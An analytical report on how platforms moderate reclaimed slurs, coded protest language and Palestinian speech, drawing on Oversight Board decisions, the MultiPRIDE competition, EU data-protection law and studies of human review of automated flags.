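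In September 2025 a Brazilian user posted a nine-image carousel about older lesbians whose relationships other people had passed off as close friendships. Two images contained *sapatão*, a Brazilian slur for lesbians that the user said lesbians like herself were reclaiming. According to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, published in April 2026, Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur. Meta restored the image after the Board asked about it, and Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) confirms that the removal was a mistake.

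In an earlier case about a poem posted in Argentina, the Board found that moderators could not see the whole carousel. A similar fault could explain why a reviewer missed the positive context of the Brazilian post, but not why anyone would find a slur in the image that Meta removed.

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (June 2026) covers five posts from 2025. Meta removed all five and restored them after the Board intervened.

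| Country | Word | Use in the post | Meta's reason for restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | *poústis*, a slur for gay men | A transgender drag queen's self-description in a podcast clip | Self-referential |
| Germany | *ibne*, a Turkish slur for gay men | A Turkish speaker's self-description in a video filmed in Berlin | Self-referential |
| Ecuador | *cholo*, a derogatory term for poorer Indigenous and mestizo people | A friendly reply to another user | Often endearing in Ecuador |
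| United States | "cracker", a slur for white people | A white rapper's answer to a Black rapper's lyrics, which used the n-word | Self-referential |
| India | *chamar*, a casteist term for Dalits | The story of Udaiya Chamar, a revolutionary who fought British rule | Raised awareness of Dalit history |

In the Indian case the slur was also part of the hero's name, so the user could hardly have told the hero's story without it. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) accepts that all five removals were errors.

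The three decisions from 2025 and 2026 do not show whether a person or a program made the original mistakes. They also cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because users decide whether to appeal, the Board selects only a few of their cases, and it issues this kind of short decision only when Meta has already admitted an error.

Meta's audits could provide an error rate. In September 2024 the Oversight Board asked the company to publish accuracy results that were comparable across languages or regions. By June 2026 Meta had launched the first version of a new measurement system but had not shared the data. It had earlier given the Board some precision figures for its hate-speech policy. Such figures would help little here unless they separated reclaimed slurs from other posts, which Meta's assessments did not do in 2022.

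### Palestinian words and symbols

Political speech can also contain words on a platform's slur lists. In December 2025 the Board overturned the removal of a comment about Kenyan politics that contained "tugeges", which Meta translates as "retarded Kikuyu" (Meta, *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, 2025). The largest recent collection of complaints about protest speech concerns Palestinians and their supporters.

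Cristiano analysed 3,520 cases that users had reported to 7amleh between January 2021 and December 2025. Meta had suspended the account in 34% of them, restricted it in 30% and removed content in 25%. The sample includes only users who complained because they thought Meta had treated them wrongly, so it cannot show how often Meta makes mistakes. The researchers could see both the content and Meta's decision in only 620 cases.

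Most of this evidence does not concern hate-speech rules. The researchers could identify the rule applied in 1,144 cases, sometimes by inferring it from the post. Of these, 7% fell under Meta's hate-speech policy and 57% under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, which restricts support for terrorist and other violent groups. One journalist lost the right to broadcast live for 90 days after quoting a report in *Haaretz*, an Israeli newspaper, about how the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar had fought Israeli soldiers.

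Meta assigned a single meaning to *shaheed*, a common Arabic word often translated as "martyr". It treated the word as praise when a user applied it to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, but many Palestinians use it for anyone killed in the conflict. Meta acknowledged that the word accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase, according to Al Jazeera's *Meta’s oversight board urges Facebook, Instagram to lift ban on ‘shaheed’*.

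Cristiano found 17 cases involving the word and judged 12 of them wrongful. In one, Meta had removed a man's tribute to his dead mother. In July 2024, on the Board's advice, Meta agreed to allow the word unless the post otherwise praised violence or broke its rules. The dataset contains no later cases, although about seven would have been expected at the earlier rate. This suggests that the change worked, but the numbers are small.

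The evidence about the Palestinian flag is thinner. Instagram removed a picture of women holding the flag at a graduation ceremony, and another user received a warning for a post that contained only the flag emoji. Cristiano concludes that the flag itself triggers enforcement, which is possible, but the report describes only a few such cases. Users also usually contacted 7amleh after a penalty, so the researchers often could not see what had led to it.

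7amleh, which belongs to Meta's programme for trusted outside organisations, appealed to the company in 2,828 cases. Meta reversed its decision in 926 of them, about a third. Cristiano also argues that mistakes became more common after 7 October 2023, but the report's figures conflict. The share of restored cases rises from 24% to 30% in one comparison and from 2.2% to 44.2% in another.

Meta rejects accusations of bias. Ahmed, Rodelo and colleagues (April 2025) reported in *Meta whistleblowers reveal alleged Israeli-led censorship global campaign targeting pro-Palestinian speech* that, according to leaked data, the company had complied with 94% of Israel's takedown requests. A copy of their article on Portside, a news site, adds that Meta removed more than 90,000 posts in response, in an average of 30 seconds. Meta (2025) replied that it does not remove posts simply because a government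 asks. It said it first checks whether a post breaks its own rules and, if not, carries out a legal review and then assesses the effect on human rights.

Both accounts can be true, because a post that fails the first check never reaches the later reviews, and a decision within 30 seconds leaves little time for a person to consider context. Meta's reply came before Cristiano's report. Kishtwari (2026) asked the company for comment when the report came out, but *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* includes no response.

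### Self-censorship and the price of a disguise

People who have had a post removed can avoid the subject in future or disguise their words. Self-censorship is hard to measure because it leaves no post to count, and 7amleh's data cover only people who posted and then complained. But penalties give users a reason to keep quiet, and Meta's failure to explain them may make users more cautious than its rules require. Meta did not answer 1,355 of 7amleh's appeals and rejected another 274 without naming a rule. Users who don't know which word caused a penalty can't avoid just that word, so they may drop the whole subject.

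Algospeak lets people keep discussing a subject, but each altered word can make the post harder to follow. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, published in May 2026, tries to measure this trade-off. The researchers wrote 20 English sentences containing misinformation about COVID-19. They used GPT-4o to pick out the words that most revealed each sentence as misinformation, then made versions with one to five of those words altered. Doing this with seven kinds of disguise produced 700 versions.

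Seven language models then did two tasks. They judged whether each version contained misinformation, which tested detection, and they tried to recover the original words, which stood in for a reader's understanding. The researchers expected understanding (U) to follow an S-shaped curve as the number of altered words (d) increased:

U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here β is the number of altered words at which half the audience still understands the message, and α sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. The study's main measure, Majority Understandable Modulation, is the amount of alteration beyond which most of the audience can no longer follow most of the messages. (The paper also applies the term to the point at which most models stop detecting the misinformation, which is a separate threshold.)

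The table shows both thresholds for GPT-4o-mini, the model that the paper analyses in most detail.

| Disguise | Altered words before it missed half the misinformation | Altered words before it failed to recover half the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Respelling as another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Respelling as a non-word | More than 5 | More than 5 |
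| Spelling by sound | More than 5 | More than 5 |

A disguise helps its author only if the detector stops recognising the misinformation before readers stop understanding the message. Within the tested range, only respelling a word as another word met this condition, and it did so narrowly. Code words hid the misinformation with the fewest changes, but they also made the message unintelligible almost immediately. An appendix gives GPT-4o-mini's detection threshold as 3.7 code words instead of 2.7, but its figures still show all seven models losing the meaning of the code words before they stopped detecting the misinformation.

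Detection fell significantly as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and disguise, and understanding fell significantly in 33. Simple respellings such as "Kovit" for "Covid" made little difference to detection, probably because the models were trained on many misspellings and standard substitutions.

The study probably underestimates how well people understand algospeak, because it used no human readers. Its models had to interpret substitutes that a researcher had just invented, whereas TikTok users learn "unalive" from seeing it repeatedly. The paper's theory predicts that shared knowledge lets a group understand more heavily disguised language. A close community could therefore disguise its posts more to avoid detection than a campaign trying to reach strangers could. The results cover only one topic, and the researchers did not test hate speech or political persuasion.

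GPT-4o-mini could flag a sentence as misinformation even when it could not recover the replaced words, presumably because the remaining words revealed the subject. A protester who disguises only the most sensitive word may be flagged in the same way.

The paper treats people who use algospeak as malicious. It argues that pushing them from loose paraphrase towards more formal disguises, such as abbreviations, is useful because these disguises are easier to detect and harder for newcomers to follow. But the same pressure would also make a protest movement's posts harder to follow, and the movement would lose some of the strangers it hopes to recruit.

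### How substitutes become new targets

When a substitute becomes popular, moderators have a reason to add it to their rules or training data. The Oversight Board recommended doing so in February 2026, after Meta left up two posts that used monkey emojis to compare Black people to monkeys. One was a Brazilian video about football players. The other was a comment in Ireland in which a user looked forward to "glorious fun" with Black people in the street.

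Meta's classifier classified the Brazilian post as harmless and could not confidently identify the Irish comment as English. Human reviewers then rejected appeals from users who had reported the post and the comment. The Board asked Meta to audit the training data for its hate-speech systems and to update them regularly with examples of emojis in all languages, including new hateful uses.

The recommendation addresses a real failure but could harm the people it is meant to protect. When the Board searched popular posts, it found the same emoji in complaints about racism and in jokes by users who appeared to be Black. If the new training examples are mostly abusive, a classifier could learn to treat the emoji itself as a sign of hate, as earlier classifiers did with reclaimed words. Meta told the Board that it does not consider emojis violations in themselves, and that its classifiers prioritise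 explicit violations to limit wrongful removals.

Meta's rule on the red triangle shows how a ban on one expression can spread to another. Hamas marks Israeli targets in its videos with an upside-down red triangle, and since late 2023 many people have used the emoji to express solidarity with Palestinians. The Intercept (2024) obtained internal guidelines in which Meta treats the emoji as a possible stand-in for Hamas. The guidelines call for removal when a user is clearly discussing the conflict and uses the emoji to glorify, support or represent Hamas's violence.

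The guidelines also cover some uses with no connection to violence, such as a triangle as a profile picture. One of their examples of banned content is a hashtag, with no emoji, that combines the word "triangle" with a reference to a Hamas spokesperson. The rule could therefore still apply to people who had switched from the emoji to the word.

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford legal scholar, objected that Meta would never remove every mention of "Hamas", so treating the triangle as a substitute for the name cannot justify removing every triangle. Meta did not respond to *The Intercept*'s questions. It enforced the rule only in cases flagged internally, so the guidelines are not evidence that software was searching for the symbol.

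Altered spelling does not reliably protect political criticism either. In November 2025 an Israeli activist reposted a video of the historian Ilan Pappé on Instagram, with a caption accusing "Zi0s" of wanting supremacy. According to Cristiano, Meta suspended the account under its hate-speech policy over this and another repost. Since July 2024 the policy has covered some attacks on "Zionists", such as dehumanising comparisons and calls for harm, where the word stands for Jews or Israelis. Cristiano regards the caption as criticism of a political project.

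If the activist wrote a zero to avoid a filter, it did not work, but the case does not show whether software recognised the spelling or another user reported the post. No one appears to have followed a single protest term from its first removals to the use of a substitute and then to the substitute's removal.

Discovery software could shorten that cycle, because moderators could use one substitute as a seed term to find the next. Terms that hateful users have abandoned could also stay on the platform's list and mainly catch their critics, as with "Willie Horton".

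## Using the author's identity to tell reclaimed words from abuse

The Italian word *frocio* is a slur for a gay man, but many gay Italians use it for themselves and their friends. The experiment by Dorn and colleagues showed that whether such a post is harmful often depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the text alone. An obvious remedy is to give the classifier information about the author.

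The easiest source of information about an author's identity is their social media biography, where some people mention their sexuality, give their pronouns or display a rainbow flag. A classifier could process the biography along with the post and treat a slur more leniently if the author seemed to belong to the group the slur targets. If biographies are informative, this should reduce misclassification. But the software would have to estimate each author's sexual orientation or gender identity.

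### The MultiPRIDE competition

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested this remedy as part of EVALITA, a regular evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Nineteen teams entered systems that had to decide whether the author of a post was using an LGBTQ+ term in a reclaimed way.

The organisers collected 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022: 1,811 in Italian, 1,711 in English and 1,461 in Spanish. They searched existing collections for slurs and other LGBTQ+ terms, then kept posts that also contained words such as "pride", "rainbow" or "rights". The 165 annotators were native speakers, and the organisers tried to balance them by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+. Five annotators judged each post, and the majority decided its label.

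One track provided only the text of each post, in all three languages. The other added the author's biography but covered only Italian and Spanish, because the English collection had no biographies. Teams trained their systems on 60% of the posts, and the organisers tested them on the rest. Each system's score was the average of two F1 scores, one for reclaimed posts and one for all other posts.

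| Language | Reclaimed posts | Annotator agreement (alpha) | Best score, text only | Best score, with biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 19% | 0.60 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| Spanish | 15% | 0.30 | 0.778 | 0.738 |
| English | 9% | 0.16 | 0.642 | No track |

Agreement here is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The systems did best in the language where people agreed most and worst where they agreed least. Part of the reason is probably that another five people might reverse a label decided by three votes to two, so a system can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. The English annotators also had no biographies to consult, which may have added to their disagreement.

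However, the languages differed in more than agreement. Italian also had the most reclaimed examples to learn from, and some Italian words were almost enough on their own to show whether a use was reclaimed. In the Italian test posts, *forcio* and its variants, apparently scrambled spellings of *frocio*, appeared 61 times, always in reclaimed use. The word *trans* appeared 456 times, and 451 of those uses were not reclaimed. The competition covered only three languages, which is too few to separate these causes.

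The figures for *trans* also show that posts labelled "not reclaimed" are not necessarily abusive. Some are neutral discussion, such as arguments about legislation. A platform that removed every post with that label would delete much ordinary conversation about transgender people, so a high score in the competition does not by itself make a system suitable for moderation.

### Whether biographies helped

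Adding biographies did not reliably improve scores. Of the 24 entries with scores for both tracks, including the organisers' own baselines, nine scored higher with biographies and fifteen scored lower. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15.

The best Italian score rose slightly with biographies, from 0.898 to 0.902, but the published precision and recall imply that the two winning systems each made 44 mistakes on the 725 test posts. The text-only winner missed 29 of the 139 reclaimed posts and wrongly accepted 15 others as reclaimed. The winner with biographies missed 22 and wrongly accepted 22. People who reclaim slurs would prefer the second system, but it might let through more abuse. In Spanish, the best system with biographies found only 35 of the 88 reclaimed posts, while the best text-only system found 52. The best English system found 22 of the 59 reclaimed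 posts and wrongly accepted 45 others.

This result surprised the organisers, because context about authors had greatly improved results in an earlier EVALITA competition on detecting people's stance towards a topic. Teams whose scores fell blamed the content of the biographies. Many contained only generic text such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which diluted the useful signals in the post. Biographies also contained many emojis, which were rare in the data used to train one team's model.

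A simple system did nearly as well as the winner without any information about the author. *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) describes a classifier that weighs individual words, short phrases and fragments of words. It came second in the Italian text-only track with a score of 0.896. When the authors' biographies were added, its score fell to 0.883, and it found 102 of the 139 posts with reclaimed words instead of 113. About 92% of the Italian posts in the training data came with a biography, so missing biographies do not explain the fall. During development, adding biographies had improved the score in one test and reduced it in another, so their effect was inconsistent.

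Crescenzi and colleagues conclude that reclaimed language on Italian social media depends heavily on explicit words. The way the organisers chose the posts may partly explain this finding. They kept only posts with words such as "pride", which probably favoured reclaimed uses with obvious signals, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A friend's joke with no such word would be harder to classify from the text, and information about its author could matter more. The competition therefore shows only that biographies added little for these posts, and identity may still affect what a slur means.

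### How AIWizards modelled identity

Most teams that used biographies simply joined them to the text of the post. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, describe a more elaborate system, with a separate component for the author's identity. They assumed that LGBTQ+ people are more likely than others to use certain slurs in a reclaimed way, and built the system in stages:

1. They fine-tuned a text encoder, a small language model that turns text into a vector, to recognise reclaimed use from the competition's labels.
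2. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, each tweet with its author's biography. It answered 1 if it judged the author to be part of the LGBT community and 0 if not. It answered 1 for 430 of the 1,086 Italian examples and 362 of the 876 Spanish ones.
3. They trained a second encoder, the user encoder, to reproduce DeepSeek's answers from the same tweets and biographies.
4. They combined the two encoders' vectors with a learned gate and trained the whole system to recognise reclaimed use.

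The gate works as follows, where h_text and h_user are the vectors from the two encoders:

g = σ(W₂ · tanh(W₁ · [h_text :: h_user]))

h_fused = g ⊙ h_text + (1 − g) ⊙ h_user

The symbol :: joins the two vectors end to end, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W₁ and W₂ are grids of numbers that the system learns. The function tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1, and σ maps the final results to values between 0 and 1.

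Each entry of g sets how much of the matching entry in the fused vector comes from the text encoder. If an entry of g is 0.8, and the matching entries are 0.5 in the text vector and −1 in the user vector, the fused entry is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2. Because the system calculates a new g for each post, it can in principle rely on the text when the wording is clear and on the user encoder when it is not.

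The extra component brought no measurable benefit. Over five runs on the development data, the model with this component averaged an F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, while a single encoder that received the same tweets and biographies averaged 0.90 and 0.67. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.28 for Italian and p = 0.17 for Spanish). Tedeschini and Fasulo describe the two designs as statistically equivalent, but a non-significant result does not establish equivalence, and their development set of about 160 Italian and 130 Spanish posts was too small to detect small effects.

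On the official test, their best Italian score was 0.856, compared with 0.898 for the organisers' baseline with biographies. The Spanish scores were almost level, at 0.695 and 0.697. The Italian gap may be unreliable, because the organisers' detailed results for that baseline are identical to those for the best text-only system, which could be a copying error.

The system also wrongly classified as reclaimed a tweet that called its targets a rainbow rabble of "froci" and lesbians and hoped the coronavirus would clean them out. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that the gate may have given the user encoder too much weight, although they could not establish the cause. If they are right, the system could excuse open abuse from a user who appears to belong to the targeted group, and an abuser could exploit this by putting a rainbow flag in their biography.

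### A safeguard that guesses sexual orientation

The user encoder reached an F1 of 0.74 in Italian and 0.78 in Spanish. These scores measure how well it reproduced DeepSeek's guesses about whether users were LGBTQ+. Nobody asked the users themselves, so the encoder's real accuracy is unknown and could be much lower. Tedeschini and Fasulo designed the system to protect LGBTQ+ people from misclassification, but it now contains a component that guesses whether users are LGBTQ+.

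Such a component could expose people who have not disclosed their sexuality online. DeepSeek's instructions were to consider how a person writes and any other relevant factor, so it could label an author who had stated nothing, as well as one who writes "lesbian" in a public biography. A guess, right or wrong, could endanger someone whose family, employer or government is hostile. The system would also treat people who hide their identity well as outsiders, so their posts would gain little protection.

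Tedeschini and Fasulo recognise the danger of profiling. In their defence, they say that they used the labels only as rough supervision during training, report no findings about individuals, and do not claim to identify anyone accurately. They write that the label captures textual evidence of affiliation or solidarity and is not an attempt to infer a protected attribute. On their project page, they add that they did not design the user encoder to identify or expose anyone's LGBTQ+ identity and do not endorse that use.

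The defence holds for the published results, because they are averages that don't reveal anyone's orientation. The experiment also adds little to what a hostile person could already do, since anyone can ask a language model the same question.

It is less convincing as an account of how the system works. The prompt in Tedeschini and Fasulo's appendix does not mention solidarity or affiliation. It instructs the model to decide whether the user "is part of the LGBT community" (in translation), and the model applied that test to nearly 2,000 pairs of tweets and biographies. After the third stage, the user encoder is a working classifier for the same question, and anyone who kept a copy could run it on other people. The final stage trains the encoder for the main task, which may make it worse at predicting affiliation. But Tedeschini and Fasulo wanted it to retain such signals, and someone could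 probably recover them by training a small classifier on its vectors.

In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) turned Reddit comments into vectors and trained simple classifiers to predict the commenters' attributes from them, such as gender, country of origin and personality type. The classifiers often did better than a naive guess, although the results varied with the attribute and the subject of the comments. The study did not test sexual orientation, but it suggests that discarding the labels after training does not remove the information from the vectors.

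The promise to use labels only in training would also protect authors less on a live platform, because the user encoder has to process every new post and biography to supply the gate with its output. A platform could discard that output at once, but it would have reasons to keep it, such as explaining its decisions. If another user complained that a slur had stayed up, the explanation might in effect be that the software had classified the author as gay.

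A platform would also have an incentive to collect more information, since many biographies are uninformative. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) describes the threat from an outsider who gathers weak clues from all of a person's public posts, including images, and combines them with web and map searches. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that infers attributes such as age, income and occupation from people's post histories. The system succeeded 86.7% of the time on one benchmark and 84.6% on another, and usually cited the posts behind each inference. Removing those posts reduced its success more than removing the same number at random, so a similar tool could help people find the posts that give them away. In a moderation system, this technique would make guesses about identity more accurate, which might reduce misclassification but would reveal more about users.

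### Inferred orientation in EU law

In the European Union, a platform that labelled its users in this way would probably need a legal exception. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, specially protects data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) notes in a press release. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless one of its listed exceptions applies. It does not name gender identity, but an "LGBT" label covers both sexual orientation and gender identity.

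The court has ruled that data can fall under Article 9 even if they reveal a person's orientation only through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction" (quoted in IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals). The leading case, from 2022, concerned Lithuanian officials whose declarations of interests were published online. A declaration that named a husband, wife or partner could reveal the official's orientation.

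Two later rulings close possible loopholes. In July 2023 the court decided a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority over data Meta collected from people's visits to other websites and apps. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), the prohibition applies in principle wherever the processing "allows information falling within one of those categories to be revealed". A company therefore cannot avoid it simply by processing the data for another purpose, such as advertising or moderation. *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, likewise concludes that the mere possibility of an inference is enough for the prohibition to apply.

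An advertisement on the Romanian online marketplace Russmedia made claims about a woman's sex life. In December 2025 the court held that such claims are sensitive data whether or not they are true, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025). By the same reasoning, a platform could not defend an identity classifier by arguing that its guesses are often wrong.

None of these cases involved a hate-speech classifier, so applying them to one is an inference. Exceptions could also apply. A user can give explicit consent, and the GDPR's exception for scientific research might cover an experiment such as AIWizards but would fit routine moderation poorly. Another exception covers data that are "manifestly made public" by the person concerned, as quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Schrems v Meta* (2024). A public biography containing the word "lesbian" might qualify. A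 guess based on writing style is much less likely to, because the author did not publish the identity being guessed. In the 2023 case, the court held that information people enter on other sites counts as public only if they have explicitly chosen to make it available to everyone.

IAPP asks how far this reasoning extends. Taken literally, it could apply to far more than systems with a user encoder. People who reclaim a slur normally belong to the group it targets, so someone could infer an author's orientation even from a "reclaimed" label based on text alone. A platform that stored these labels with account names would be building a list of probable LGBTQ+ users, even if it never looked at their profile biographies. It could reduce this risk by recording that a post may stay up without keeping the reason.

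### Remedies that need no guess about identity

A post's wording provides some of the useful evidence. Dingeo and Viviani (2026) found in *DataSummit at MultiPRIDE* that first-person forms such as "I" and "we" predominated more often in reclaimed posts than in others. This fits the idea that people who reclaim a slur are usually talking about themselves, whereas abusers address or describe someone else. A classifier can use this clue without building a profile of the author. This clue can mislead, because a troll can write "we" and a friend can write "you" affectionately. Earlier tests by Dorn and colleagues found that language models made poor use of such wording.

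Dingeo and Viviani combined the pronoun clue with a less private one, checking biographies for the rainbow, rainbow flag and transgender flag emojis to spot members of the community. The most common of these emojis had a relative frequency of 18.7% for reclaimed posts and 8.8% for the rest, so it is a weak guide to how someone uses a slur. Their system scored below the organisers' baseline in both languages, and the published results do not show the separate effect of either clue.

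A platform could instead define reclaimed use in a language model's instructions, but in Chance and Chang's audit, these definitions improved some systems' scores and lowered others'. Two of the moderation systems, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, do not accept such instructions. The models also repeated the definitions' vocabulary whichever answer they gave. For the n-word, "reclamatory" became the most characteristic term in their explanations of why a post was derogatory. The definitions therefore seem to have changed how the models justified their answers more than how well they understood the posts.

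A moderator who can see that two people have been joking for an hour has good evidence about whether a slur between them is abusive, whatever their orientation. Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez (2026), in *I2C At MultiPRIDE*, say that intent is hard to judge partly because conversation history and user information are missing. But the competition supplied no conversations, so it cannot show how much they would help. Using them would also mean checking other people's posts, and a long enough conversation may reveal the participants' identities anyway. A platform could limit both risks by using only the few messages around the slur.

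Better training data avoid the need for extra information about a new post's author. Crescenzi and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the choice of data matters. When they added material from an Italian collection of posts about LGBTQ+ people, in which many of the slurs were hateful, the number of reclaimed posts their text-only system found fell from 113 to 97 of 139. Examples from inside the community, such as the harmless queer slang in SLAyiNG, might have the opposite effect.

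Ganesh HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this for MultiPRIDE, described in *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*. To adapt a multilingual model to LGBTQ+ discussion, they gave it extra training in filling in missing words in the competition's posts before training it to classify them. Their official scores beat the organisers' baseline in Spanish but not in Italian or English. This is a poor test of training on in-group text, because the posts also included hostile and neutral ones from outsiders, and the team made several other changes to the training.

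Voluntary self-description would let authors decide what to disclose. Before posting, a user could indicate that a slur refers to themselves or to friends who welcome it. The drag performer whose Instagram post Meta removed in 2024 gave such an explanation, but only on appeal. If the platform clearly asked for consent, this approach would also have a firmer basis in EU law than guessing the author's identity. None of the MultiPRIDE teams tested it. Trolls could make false declarations, so moderators would still need to consider the post itself.

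Users might also not be entirely free to choose whether to disclose their identity. A user may feel forced to come out to a company to keep a post up, and someone in a country that punishes homosexuality may not dare to. A statement that covers only one use of one word, and that the platform deletes after the check, would reveal less than a permanent field on a profile.

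## Human review and the judgement of community members

As a safeguard, researchers most often propose that a person check the software's output before anyone acts on it. Sasse and colleagues recommend this for EarShot but do not specify who should review the output, how much the reviewer would have to read, or what the reviewer would need to know about the communities concerned.

### How much a reviewer would have to read

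On the Twitter collection, EarShot's DIRECT version found 82 of the 136 hidden terms (60.29%) at a precision of 0.94%. Sasse and colleagues do not report how many terms it proposed, but the published scores imply a total of about 8,700 (82 ÷ 0.0094). A reviewer would have to reject about 105 terms for every one they accepted.

A reviewer can't tell from the word "Skype" alone whether people are using it as a code, so they would need to see each term in use. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that 25 professional moderators at Snapchat spent an average of 18 seconds on each post. At that speed, one person could get through 8,700 terms in about 44 hours if they spent 18 seconds on each, which might be manageable. Reading five posts per term would take about 220 hours, or five and a half working weeks, and the platform would have to repeat the work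 after every new search.

Judging the terms correctly is harder than finding time to review them. Sasse and colleagues reviewed their best systems' output themselves and seem to have accepted some words because of the hateful language around them. In one of the posts they quote for "brainwashing", the author denies that the truth is brainwashing, and the antisemitism is in an open slur later in the sentence. In a Gab post about the expulsion of Jews, they treat the verb "echo" as an allusion to the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names. The post seems hostile, but its author may have used "echo" in the ordinary sense. A platform that added such words to its list might trust the list more because a person had checked it.

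Moderators who check individual posts also face a large volume of material. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. No classifier combined high precision with high recall, and GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many that weren't. The best classifiers still placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using software to rank posts and people to make the decisions.

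By these figures, moderators who read all of that top 3.2% would find about one hateful tweet in every 22. Many of the rest would be posts that classifiers confuse with hate, such as swearing or quotations of someone else's abuse. Reviewers could correct the software's mistake or repeat it each time they judged one of these posts.

Platforms have not hired enough people to review posts in every language. Tonneau and colleagues simulated review using the numbers of moderators that Twitter had reported. Reviewers prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages, and Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. Tonneau and colleagues argue that this was a choice, because preventing 80% of the engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of annual revenue. The simulation did not measure how often reviewers would clear harmless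 posts.

### Whether reviewers correct the software or follow it

Review can correct errors only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowd workers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. In the main experiment, workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed, while workers who saw its suggestions chose between 81% and 87%. The suggestions did not make the work faster, but most groups who saw them felt more confident in their answers.

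Some of this shift may have been an improvement, since a suggestion can draw attention to a theme that a reader has missed. But the shift also distorts evaluation. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. A platform could overstate its detector's accuracy in the same way if it measured the detector against the decisions of moderators who had seen the detector's flags.

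Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested whether people would catch deliberate errors in an AI's advice. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. When the AI was wrong, 46% of those who saw a single suggestion chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the AI was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who weighed the arguments took longer, with a median of 236 seconds against 204.

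The AI's most damaging errors were suggestions close to the right answer. Reviewers may therefore find it hard to reject a plausible mistake, such as a flag that treats a reclaimed slur as an attack. However, the participants were not moderators, and the AI's advice only concerned illegal posts, so the experiment cannot show how often people would clear a harmless post that software had flagged.

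Professional moderators may be harder to mislead. In one study, 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts, a third with no explanation, a third with the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with the offending words highlighted. One in ten posts was harmless, and another tenth were hateful but came with a wrong explanation. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on those posts. Without explanations, individual accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%.

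This is the best evidence here that experienced reviewers can judge posts independently of the flags, but the test was easy in one respect. Nine posts in ten broke the rules, so a moderator who trusted every flag would usually have been right. With a list from EarShot's DIRECT version, the same moderator would almost always be wrong.

Evidence from a live site is harder to interpret. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a 2020 study of Wikipedia, examined a system that marks suspicious edits for volunteer moderators. Flagging made edits more likely to be reversed, and other editors were less likely to undo those reversals. The flags may have led to better decisions or discouraged people from questioning bad ones. The effect on reversals was strongest for edits by established users, whom moderators might otherwise have trusted without checking. In that respect, flagging made moderation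 fairer to newcomers.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, also found mixed effects when 50 participants judged disputes between customers and merchants. Advice labelled as coming from AI reduced most of the participants' biases towards the more powerful side but amplified a few. (The researchers had actually based the advice on the judgements of real moderators, so the experiment tested the label as much as the technology.)

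None of these studies focused on coded language or reclaimed slurs, which may be especially hard to review quickly. The Snapchat moderators said that in their regular work they were most often unsure because of slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context. Li and colleagues cite field research in which moderators who were under pressure or working with vague rules were stricter towards people who wrote directly or in the vernacular. Time pressure could therefore harm the speakers whom review is supposed to protect the most. The size of that effect is unknown because the Snapchat study recorded how long moderators took but did not vary how long they had.

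The amount of human review also differs between platforms. According to X's 2024 transparency report, cited in *HateBuffer* (2025), software alone handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech. Meta, by contrast, has been giving more of this work to language models.

### Whether members of a community agree

Members of the group that a slur targets can supply some of the missing context. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether group members agree with one another. The study produced the collection of posts that Chance and Chang used to audit language models.

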